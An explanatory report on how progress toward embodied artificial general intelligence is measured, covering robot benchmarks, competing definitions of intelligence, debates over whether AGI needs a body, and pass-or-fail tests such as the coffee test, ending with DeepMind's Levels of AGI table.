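# Measuring progress toward embodied artificial general intelligence

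## What is being measured, and the kinds of barometer in use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with broad, human-level ability. Authors disagree about which abilities count and which humans to compare the machine with, and many consider only what a person can do at a computer. Embodied AGI is a more demanding goal because the machine must also perceive and act in the physical world through a robot body, well enough to cook a meal or repair an engine. Nobody has built one, but several people and organisations publish figures meant to show how close existing machines have come. In this report, "barometer" means any published score, level, percentage or index meant to show progress toward a goal over time.

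Barometers are useful partly because forecasts and demonstration videos are poor guides to progress. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, plotted decades of forecasts about household and general-purpose robots and found them mostly too optimistic. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst told Time magazine that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister expected a robot in every Korean household by 2020. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a demonstration video may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot cannot yet handle. Hardly anyone outside the robotics companies can try a general-purpose robot for themselves, as they could a chatbot, so the public has to rely on other people's counts of what worked.

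### Benchmarks, episodes and success rates

Loading a dishwasher is an example of what goes into such a count. It is one of ten tasks in AA-Robotics-Sim, a test that the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). An AI model controls a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The robot has to move a dish from a table to the dishwasher rack. The attempt succeeds if the dish ends up resting in the rack with the robot's hands away from it.

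A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with rules for running and scoring them. A benchmark for robots has many more parts than a list of questions and answers. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu et al., 2026) describes it as a compound system of task specifications, environments, metrics, evaluation scripts and release policies, each of which can fail differently. If the task is to put a plate in a rack, someone has to model a rack that will hold the plate, decide whether a plate lying flat across the prongs counts, write the script that checks, and keep the test scenes out of the models' training data.

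An episode is one attempt at one task from a fresh start. Artificial Analysis changes the room, lighting and layout between episodes, so a sequence of movements that worked once may not work again. The success rate is the share of episodes that meet the full pass condition. There is no partial credit, so a robot that carries a dish across the room and drops it on the open door scores the same as one that never moves. Across all the models tested, five dishes ended in the rack in 90 episodes, so the success rate was at most 6%.

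Scores that include partial credit are higher than success rates and easily confused with them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes over the ten tasks, but scored 71.0 out of 100 on Artificial Analysis's scale that also awards points for partial progress.

### Two ways for AI to control a robot

A policy is the program or model that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. In 2026, roboticists had two main ways to get one from modern AI.

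They could train a vision-language-action model (VLA) for the purpose. A VLA is trained on robot data and maps camera images and an instruction directly to movements. The training data come largely from people. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, a designer of robot tests explains that somebody steers the robot through the task by remote control hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings. The robot can then do the task.

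The first VLA was Google's RT-2, from 2023. Google took a language model that could already interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, according to Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. RT-2 took in a written prompt and a camera image and output a string of numbers giving the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. It succeeded 62% of the time in new scenarios. The largest version needed four AI chips outside the robot and issued only one to three commands a second, too slow for much delicate work. Some later VLAs are far smaller. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) lists one with 450 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with RT-2's 55 billion. The paper called VLA training the dominant approach in January 2026.

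The alternative is a general-purpose language model of the kind that answers questions and writes software. A harness, the software around the model, lets it run code, use tools and command a robot. For years such models served only as planners. Google's 2022 SayCan system could work out that cleaning a spill starts with fetching a rag, but a separate program had to make the robot fetch it. According to Williams, this changed in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, which could specify the exact positions the robot's gripper should move to. It briefly led the RoboDojo robot benchmark, ahead of dedicated VLAs.

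Language models use their harnesses differently. Some write programs, while others mostly issue direct movement commands. Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), a Chinese-language report, describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra wrote a Python program to control a physical two-armed robot and debugged it in simulation. During each run, the program called the model at set points to locate the target in the camera's colour and depth images, and conventional robotics software calculated the joint movements. The report also breaks down several models' tool calls on long simulated jobs. GPT-6.2 Astra and two Chinese models used 83 to 87% of their calls for direct movement commands, the rest for looking through the sensors, and none for code. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 used 38% for programming and file operations, including some image processing to see the scene more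 clearly.

The harness affects the result as much as the style does. In July 2026 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what the company's models can do, found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly. Models that supervised a pretrained controller, or had simple tools for orienting themselves, could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks. A language model's robot score therefore always measures the model and its harness together.

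Roboticists disagree about which approach will last. One doctoral student told Williams that a single large model might eventually handle both reasoning and movement; another objected that Astra was too slow and reacted poorly to sudden changes. By late November, general language models held the top two places in a ranking published in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every dedicated robot model, but they were still slow and expensive. In one benchmark's tests on physical robots, the best language model fully finished only a tenth of the hardest tasks, and each completed task took about half an hour and cost roughly $115 in model fees.

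### Six kinds of barometer

Many barometers use success rates as inputs, but some do not. The barometers in use fall into six kinds, which differ most clearly in what they output.

- Pass-or-fail tests output a yes or a no. In the coffee test, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and retold in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, a machine passes if it can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.
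- Ladders of levels output the name of a rung. Google DeepMind researchers proposed one in 2023 with six rungs, from "No AI" up to "Superhuman".
- Running percentages output a single number that their keeper revises as news comes in, as the writer Alan Thompson does with his countdown to AGI.
- Ability scorecards output a separate score for each of several abilities, such as memory or vision, and may combine them into a total.
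- Pooled benchmark indices output a rating calculated from results on many benchmarks. In Playground's Robot Intelligence Index, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark.
- Measures of work done output a share or a count of real jobs, for instance the proportion of an economy's tasks that robots can perform.

A single benchmark such as AA-Robotics-Sim can contribute scores to a pooled index, and it becomes a small barometer itself if its makers keep running it on new models.

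### Four readings from 2026

All four figures below date from 2026. The exposure index comes from Anthropic's *What work can robots do?*, and the last row comes from Robots' Last Exam, a simulated test of complete jobs such as making milk tea or working a checkout.

| Barometer | Reading | What the reading counts |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's countdown | 98% | Progress toward AGI, in one person's judgement |
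| Anthropic's exposure index | About three-quarters | US physical job tasks that robots can do, mostly in limited settings |
| AA-Robotics-Sim, best model | 61 of 100 | Episodes completed with a simulated humanoid |
| Robots' Last Exam, all nine models | 0 of 16 | Full workflows completed with a simulated robot body |

The table's rows give very different impressions of progress, from nearly finished at the top to barely begun at the bottom. Differences between models do not explain the spread, because GPT-6.2 Astra earned the 61 and was also among the nine models that scored zero, in results that came out three days apart. Sina reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5 of the 16 workflows when the examiners replaced the robot body with a pair of free-floating grippers, so the zero does not mean that the models had no idea how to do the jobs.

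Most of the disagreement among barometers comes from choices their makers made before testing any robots, starting with what to measure. The DeepMind researchers rated ChatGPT as "emerging AGI" on nonphysical tasks, so a machine could earn that rating without any physical ability. A single study can also measure more than one thing. Anthropic found that robots can do about three-quarters of physical tasks, but that the same robots are cost-competitive with human workers for only 0.3% of job tasks.

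The choice of tasks also affects the score. Putting one dish in a rack is a short task, while making a latte is a long-horizon task, with many dependent steps in which an early error can spoil later ones. If the robot packs the ground coffee too loosely, for example, the coffee brews badly. A robot will score higher on a benchmark of short tasks than on one of whole jobs, even if the individual movements are equally hard.

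The weighting of tasks also affects the total score, though less visibly. AA-Robotics-Sim counts its ten tasks equally. GPT-6.2 Astra got 30 of its 61 successes from three tasks on which it was perfect: playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. On the other seven, it succeeded in 31 of 70 episodes, or 44%. No model finished an episode with a single item of laundry in the washing machine, but laundry counts as much toward the total as the toy piano. A household deciding whether to buy a robot would surely weight the two differently.

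The readings also rest on different kinds of evidence. Three of those in the table don't come from physical robot trials run to produce them. AA-Robotics-Sim and Robots' Last Exam use simulation, so they don't measure the sim-to-real gap, the difference between performance in simulation and on a physical robot. Thompson's percentage is based on his interpretation of events. Sample sizes vary too. Artificial Analysis gave each model ten scored episodes per task, while Robots' Last Exam ran each model once on each job in each mode, so a single unlucky slip could make a model fail the whole workflow.

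Finally, the barometers differ in who keeps score. Thompson alone decides when to change his percentage. Anthropic publishes the exposure index and also sells language models that people now use to control robots. Playground invites developers to submit their models for evaluation, so it benefits from their interest. Some scores are far easier for outsiders to check than others. The pass condition for the dishwasher task fits in one line, and Artificial Analysis posts videos of the episodes, so anyone can check the count by watching them.

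## Deciding what general intelligence means and whether it needs a body

Measuring progress toward general intelligence requires a definition of it, and many exist. Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered the largest collection of definitions they knew of before proposing their own in *Universal Intelligence*. Four definitions matter most for what follows: success across all possible environments, efficiency at learning new skills, parity with an average person, and parity with a well-educated one. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

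### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter looked for what earlier definitions of intelligence had in common and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wanted a measure that would work for a person, a dog, a robot or a chatbot, so they described every test in the same minimal way. An agent sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and a reward, a number that is higher when things are going well. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In chess, the actions are moves and the reward comes with a win. In a kitchen, the actions might be motor commands, with a reward when the coffee is ready.

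The agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of its results:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the universal intelligence of the agent $\pi$.
- $\mu$ is one environment. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
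- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

An environment that takes 20 bits to describe therefore counts for about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. Agents that expect simple patterns tend to do well under this weighting. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula.

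The measure ranks some machines sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue could do nothing else. A basic program that keeps a table of which actions led to rewards would score higher. But nobody can calculate any agent's exact score, because no program can compute $K$ in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, warned that building a practical test from the definition was not straightforward.

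Legg and Hutter's measure would also be a poor guide to embodied AGI. Its sum includes physical tasks, since the definition does not specify any sensors or limbs. But a realistic kitchen presumably takes a much longer program to describe than chess does, so it would carry very little weight, and an agent could fail in every kitchen and its score would hardly change. Legg and Hutter suspected that even humans might not score especially high, since much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses.

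### Efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, rejected a universal scale and defined intelligence relative to a stated range of tasks. He also thought measuring skill alone was a mistake, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its priors (what it knew before learning began), its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from anything it has encountered.

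Suppose two robots can both load a dishwasher, but one learned from ten demonstrations and the other from ten thousand. If they started with the same knowledge and were tested in equally unfamiliar kitchens, the robot that needed ten is more intelligent. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, accordingly defines AGI as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency, so accuracy alone would be a bad measure of what Chollet had in mind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that the puzzles may measure aptitude for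 one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

The puzzles involve no physical action, and Chollet set aside sensorimotor knowledge, such as how one's own limbs move, when comparing people with machines. Still, his definition could apply to robots. Researchers could count the demonstrations or hours of practice a robot needs to learn an unfamiliar household task and compare that with what a person needs.

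### Matching a person

Comparisons with people are easier to explain. In *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, Alan Thompson defines AGI as a machine that performs at the level of an average (median) human. His median human for 2024–2025 is a 30-year-old woman from India who speaks two languages, has an IQ of about 100 and can hold roughly seven items in working memory. She can make coffee in a strange kitchen and assemble IKEA furniture, but cannot build a house. The description mixes populations, because he also gives her a typical score on the SAT, an American university entrance exam that most of the world's adults never take.

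Thompson also uses a stricter definition, under which the machine must understand the world at least as well as any human in practically every field and be able to act on it through a physical body. A robot that cooks as well as an average person would meet the median standard, but it would have to match a professional chef to meet the stricter one.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares machines with a well-educated adult and considers only cognitive abilities. Its questions cover calculus, microeconomics and art history, which an average adult may never have studied. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would compare machines with a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school.

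Choosing an educated adult rather than an average one as the standard matters less for physical skills than for academic ones. The written part of the test gets harder, but the housework stays about as hard because a degree doesn't help people carry dishes.

Dolgikh (2024), in *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence*, objects to grading machines on a human scale. Machine intelligence may develop differently from ours, in which case resemblance to a person would be poor evidence of how capable a machine is. This is a reasonable concern about reasoning tests, but less of a problem for household robots, which have to work with stairs, tools and cupboards designed for people.

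### Whether AGI needs a body

Early predictions about AI often included physical work. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an Internet connection. Definitions therefore left out physical ability partly because it was difficult to achieve, which doesn't show that it is irrelevant to general intelligence.

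People who argue that AGI needs a body may be making any of three claims, each of which requires different evidence and has different consequences for how to measure progress.

| A machine needs a body to... | Main argument | What a scorekeeper should do if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Become intelligent | People and animals learn by acting on the world | Expect bodiless systems to fall short even on cognitive tests |
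| Show that it is intelligent | No written test has settled the question | Require long trials in real settings |
| Be useful | Much human work is physical | Measure physical work, and not call it intelligence |

Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) argue in *Position* that a system can reach true understanding only by living in the world and learning from its interactions with it, whereas language models learn from data that people have collected. They cite a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein in which two kittens on a carousel received the same visual input, but one controlled the movement while the other was carried along. Only the kitten that controlled the movement developed normal vision.

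But both kittens had bodies, so the experiment is evidence that it helps to choose one's own actions and see what happens, which a software agent can also do. Paolo and his co-authors would accept this, since they use "embodied" for anything that perceives, influences and learns from its environment, such as an intelligent router in a telecommunications network. By that definition, a machine could meet their requirement without ever touching a physical object.

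*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesises that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient, and points out that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. But all those examples evolved, and evolution has only acted on things with bodies. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that intelligence needs grounding, a connection between symbols and the things they stand for, and that a body is only one possible source of it.

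*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) seems to weigh the evidence on embodiment well. It finds good evidence that human concepts grew out of bodily experience, but argues that this doesn't show that general intelligence requires a body. It also notes that a model which learns concepts from language and then uses them to control a body reverses the human order of development. GPT-6.2 Astra's results with a simulated humanoid suggest that this order can work, at least for short tasks.

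Tan and Jaiswal (2023) make the claim about showing intelligence in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, an essay for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They point out that there is no agreed test for AGI, so recognition will depend on a consensus among influential people. GPT-4 had passed the bar exam, but that had not produced a consensus. They predicted that most discerning AI researchers would not be fully convinced until an AI had successfully controlled a robot in live, uncontrolled conditions for an extended period.

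Thompson's page records that Mark Gubrud, who used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, declared in March 2026 that AGI had arrived, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did the same the next day. No household robot had met Tan and Jaiswal's condition by then, so evidently not everyone considers a physical demonstration essential. The prediction may still be right about most researchers, since two declarations don't amount to a consensus.

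Tan and Jaiswal also argue that planning depends on physical understanding, because nobody can plan a feasible route for a robot without considering overhead clearance and how much weight the floor will bear. But an architect can consider both from a drawing, without walking the route. A planner therefore needs knowledge of physical constraints, but it doesn't follow that it needs a body.

Few people dispute that a machine needs a body to be useful for physical work. Tan and Jaiswal call the need for embodied intelligence in general-purpose robots their clearest but perhaps least interesting argument.

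### Reasons to leave physical ability out

Hendrycks and his co-authors exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". This also has a practical advantage, because a better gripper may raise a robot's score on a physical test even though the AI has not changed. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) adds a reason of principle: people need bodies to have human intelligence, but intelligence in general should not depend on having one particular kind of body.

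However, poor hardware is only one reason why robots fail. Artificial Analysis gave all the models the same simulated humanoid, so differences between their scores must come from the models, the harness and chance. Controlling a hand well depends partly on perception, timing and planning, which most people would count as mental abilities. Tan and Jaiswal also reject the suggestion that motor control is just robotics. They say that one could use the same logic to remove vision and language from AGI, until only abstract reasoning was left.

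Even the cognitive definitions include some movement. Hendrycks and colleagues' speed tests include moving a pointer, such as a virtual mouse, quickly and accurately. Burnell and colleagues list motor movements, along with speech and text, among the outputs a system might generate.

### The Stephen Hawking objection

One of Thompson's readers challenged his physical requirement with the example of Stephen Hawking, the physicist whom ALS left almost completely paralysed. The reader argued that paralysis did not make Hawking less intelligent and that a cure would not have made him more so. Likewise, the reader said, putting a language model in a robot would make it more useful but no smarter. Thompson published the objection along with three replies.

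He begins with the meaning of "intelligence", which may include the ability to deal with new or trying situations, and asks whether anyone could deal with a trying physical situation without a body. Hawking could not have fixed a burst pipe himself, but few people would think him less intelligent for it, and he could have told somebody else what to do. This reply shows only that a body is useful, which the reader had already granted.

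Thompson's better reply is that Hawking was fully able-bodied for more than two decades before the disease began to weaken him. He had fallen over, played with balls and used pen and paper, and he may have needed that experience to become a great physicist. Hawking's case can't refute this, because he became paralysed after he had learned so much. Someone paralysed from birth would be a fairer test. But the reply concerns how a mind develops. If a machine can already solve a physics problem, an evaluator has no reason to give it a lower score for lacking physical experience.

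Thompson also says that all major IQ tests for people under 18 involve handling objects such as blocks. Legg and Hutter's history suggests that the blocks are mainly a way for people to show their reasoning without words. Francis Galton's early tests measured reaction times and physical coordination. Alfred Binet, who produced the first modern intelligence test in 1905, turned to more complex mental tasks. David Wechsler later added nonverbal problems, including assembling objects, because he thought Binet's test disadvantaged deaf people and speakers of other languages.

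The objection refutes the idea that physical ability is part of intelligence itself, since Hawking in later life would have failed Thompson's coffee and furniture tests. It doesn't settle whether a mind needs a body to develop. It is also no reason to stop measuring embodied AGI, because a robot that fails those tests can't do housework, even if it is brilliant at physics.

### Embodiment as a path to AGI in China

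The belief that AGI needs a body has influential supporters in China. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), contrasts China's approach with that of the United States and Europe, where many scientists and companies see language models as the most promising path to AGI. Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang He of Peking University call large models' lack of physical interaction a bottleneck on that path. Wang Yequan and Sun Aixin write that embodiment is widely considered either essential to AGI or part of its definition.

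Chinese official documents use similar language. In October 2024 China's National Library of Standards issued a guide to grading embodied intelligence whose final stage is AGI. In March 2025 the premier's annual work report for the first time named embodied intelligence as a technology to develop.

Some researchers who support embodiment see it as only one route to general intelligence. Huang Tiejun, founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, lists embodied models as one of three paths, alongside models based on large amounts of data and brain emulation. Chinese researchers also apply "embodied" to agents in virtual environments, so a paper on embodied AI may not involve a robot.

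Governments may also invest in robots without expecting the work to lead to AGI. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that policymakers see AGI as only a possible benefit, alongside economic growth and military power. China's growing labour shortage would give it a reason to want robots even without AGI. CSET itself cautions that embodiment will not automatically lead to AGI and that the research may only produce more capable machines.

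### Whether general intelligence has a scale

Even after researchers choose a definition of general intelligence and decide whether it needs a body, they face a more basic objection to measuring progress. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that general intelligence is an ill-structured problem. A well-structured problem, such as chess, has a known set of positions, permitted moves and a clear test for success. Nobody has such a description of general intelligence, and a generally intelligent machine would have to work out for itself which moves are available. Roitblat therefore sees no way to calculate how close anyone is to building one.

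He illustrates sudden progress with the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chequerboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. One could try millions of arrangements without success. The covering is obviously impossible once one notices that each domino must cover one square of each colour, while the two missing corners had the same colour. Before that insight, it makes no sense to call the solver 60% or 90% finished, however many arrangements they have tried.

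If AGI depends on insights of this kind, a barometer might stay flat for years and then jump, or rise steadily as researchers approach a dead end. Roitblat counts Thompson's countdown, which he cites at 88%, among the estimates with little justification.

The best reply is that a score can measure what a machine does now without measuring its distance from a goal. Chollet treats intelligence as a matter of degree. A system can cover a wider or narrower range of tasks and learn them more or less efficiently, whatever inventions made it possible. DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" also treats intelligence as continuous and multidimensional. Burnell and colleagues propose reporting the percentage of a human sample that a system outperforms on each ability. That figure would be meaningful even if the next improvement depended on an idea nobody could foresee.

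This answers Roitblat's objection to scales in general, but it doesn't justify using a percentage to show how much of the work toward general intelligence is done. A score of 98% is no reason to expect the last 2% to take one forty-ninth as long as the first 98%.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further than Roitblat and denies that general intelligence exists, in people or machines. She told Scientific American that different abilities can be in tension. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. If she is right, evaluators should report each ability separately, because improving one may weaken another, and a total score would not show the loss.

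### One system under each definition

A hypothetical system reasons extremely well, learns new kinds of puzzle from a few examples, and matches a well-educated adult in knowledge, memory, vision, hearing and speed. When its developers connect it to a good robot, it drops every cup and doesn't improve with practice.

| Definition | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Probably high, but impossible to calculate | Realistic physical tasks have very little weight |
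| Skill-acquisition efficiency | High on puzzles, low on manipulation | The result depends on the range of tasks |
| Median human, cognitive abilities only | AGI | It equals or beats an average person on all of them |
| Thompson's stricter definition | Not AGI | It cannot act competently through a body |
| Well-educated adult | AGI | Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch |

Suppose its developers then spend a year on manipulation, and the system learns to make coffee in unfamiliar kitchens and assemble furniture. Its score under the well-educated-adult definition stays at 100%, but under Thompson's stricter definition, this work removes the most obvious obstacle to calling the system AGI.

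## Writing pass-or-fail tests and ladders of levels

To apply any of these definitions to a real robot, a judge needs behavior to observe and a rule for deciding what it shows. Unlike pass-or-fail tests, ladders of levels give credit for partial progress. Either can be written in a few sentences, but most problems come from details those sentences omit.

### Coffee and furniture

Versions of the coffee test differ in whose home the robot must enter. Assembly Magazine reports that Wozniak challenged entrepreneurs to build a robot that could walk into his house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup of coffee. Scientific American retells a version in which the home belongs to a stranger. That version is much harder, because engineers could map Wozniak's kitchen in advance and practice with his coffee machine.

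*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) gives a fuller version of the test. The robot starts at the front door of a typical home. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the developers and no special knowledge of robots. The robot must knock or ring, explain itself, find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it.

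Adams and his co-authors thought a ten-year-old could do this in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice. They also thought the test would be extremely difficult to cheat, because the only economical way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore. That argument is weaker now. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a worker who can spend eight hours a day producing training data by steering a robot as it pours the same cup of coffee. If companies will pay for that, a robot might pass by practicing only coffee and still be unable to do a similar chore, such as making soup.

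Even this version doesn't specify how many homes the robot must visit, how many attempts it gets, how long it may take or what counts as making coffee. In January 2024 the robotics company Figure showed a humanoid operating a capsule machine, which requires little more than inserting a capsule and pressing a button. A strict judge might require the robot to use a filter and a kettle instead.

The furniture test, which *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* also uses, has similar gaps. A robot passes if it assembles a flat-pack IKEA product from the parts and instructions. In 2013 a team of robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built an IKEA Lack table, which is a top with four legs, in ten minutes without human intervention. Hardly anyone would call that system generally intelligent. The test would be very different if it required a wardrobe with sliding doors or allowed only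 one robot.

### The embodied Turing test

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge holds a text conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) proposed an embodied version that covers abilities people share with other animals. An artificial animal, which can be a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living one. Each species has its own test, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees.

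They would start with simple organisms such as worms and flies, then move through fish and rodents to primates. They expect matching animals' perception and movement to take most of the work, and the step from there to human-level intelligence to be considerably smaller.

The proposal doesn't specify who should judge, or for how long. A zoologist who has watched beavers for years would notice mistakes that a member of the public would miss, and a statistical comparison with recordings of real beavers might reveal differences that neither could see. Zador and his co-authors would let research groups choose which abilities to test, but they want standard challenges so that groups can compare results.

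The test also rewards imitation, so a robot that built better dams than any beaver would fail. That suits neuroscientists who want to learn how animals adapt so well. It is less useful for judging whether a robot can do housework, because the robot doesn't need to fold towels the way a person does.

### The Metaculus question

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on a forecasting site, combines physical and mental tests. It asks for the date when somebody will publicly announce a single system that meets four conditions:

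- It can reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges ask difficult questions and participants can send text, images and audio.
- It scores highly on a large set of exam questions covering many subjects.
- It scores highly on a set of programming problems.
- Given suitable robot hardware and instructions written for people, it can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent.

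The two-hour requirement makes the conversation much harder than a typical Turing test. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of conversations, but those lasted only five minutes.

The model-car condition is looser. It has no time limit and requires only one successful demonstration, so a system that failed on nine kits and completed the tenth would qualify. The requirement for a single system is meant to exclude a bundle of separate specialist programs. For example, the system should be able to describe its progress while it builds the car. How closely its parts must work together is a matter of judgement.

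Barnett (2020) opened the question in August 2020. In October 2025 the Metaculus forecasters' estimate was October 2033, and by early December 2026 it had moved to 15 April 2030. The estimate measures expectations, so it can change without any robot improving. It also depends on who is asked and how their answers are combined. Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which uses the same criteria, has shown an expected date in 2036. Part of the gap may come from Manifold's use of a mean, which a few very late dates can pull upwards, while Metaculus uses a median.

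Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* objects that a rigid model, unable to develop new capabilities for itself, might still meet all the question's conditions. This seems right. Such a model would lack the ability that matters most under Chollet's definition of intelligence.

### A coffee rule that two judges could share

A household test from 2026 shows how precise a pass condition can be. Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test Helix 2.5, a model that controls its humanoid robot. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the robot was working there without any new training. The robot tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese-language report, it had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, and fold the towel completely and place it in a basket to pass the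 towel task. There was no partial credit, and a single safety intervention by a person meant failure.

A similar approach would work for coffee. The rule below is one illustration, and other people could reasonably choose different numbers.

| Open question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Which kitchens? | 20 homes, drawn by lot from volunteers unconnected with the developer, which may not see them beforehand |
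| Is the task possible there? | A person new to the home first makes a cup within the time limit |
| How many attempts? | Two per home on different days, with the mugs and coffee in different places, for a total of 40 |
| How long? | 20 minutes from the door opening to the cup standing on a table in another room |
| What counts as coffee? | At least 150 ml, at 55°C or more, made with supplies from the home, with milk and sugar as requested |
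| What help? | The householder may answer questions and point, but may not touch the robot or move anything for it |
| What else means failure? | Remote control, a safety stop, a breakage, or a spill of more than a tablespoon |
| What preparation? | The developer declares all coffee-making practice and may not change the software between attempts |
| What is a pass? | At least 36 successes, including at least one in every home |

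The last condition prevents a robot from passing if it can't cope with some kitchens at all. Without it, a robot could fail both attempts in two homes, perhaps because they have stovetop coffee pots, and still reach 36.

Twenty minutes is generous for a person, but a filter machine may need half of that to brew, and robots can be slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that Helix 2.5 took over five minutes to fold four towels. Shen and Du's *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (2026) reports that the SeeLight S1, a Chinese household robot, served a breakfast of bread and reheated chicken in under eight minutes, though in a model apartment.

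If the robot can't find the filters, the householder can tell it to try the left-hand drawer and the attempt continues, but both judges must record a failure if the householder opens the drawer. In Figure's tidying video, a person hands the robot the basket for the toys. Similar help in this test, such as handing the robot a mug, would count as a failure.

The judges should score the videos separately and publish how often they disagree. They might still differ over whether a chipped saucer is a breakage, but such cases should be rare. The rule doesn't establish whether 90% is the right standard, and 40 attempts leave a margin of error. A pass would be evidence only about making coffee in unfamiliar homes. Adams and his co-authors listed coffee as one of seven scenarios, including learning video games and attending a preschool. They warned that developers could pass a long list of tasks with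 a "big switch statement", a collection of narrow programs with a selector that picks the right one for each task.

### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues (2023), classifies AI systems in a grid. The rows rate their performance compared with people's, and the columns separate narrow systems from general ones.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
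|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | Online marketplace where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None in 2023 |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays Go | None in 2023 |
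| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None in 2023 |

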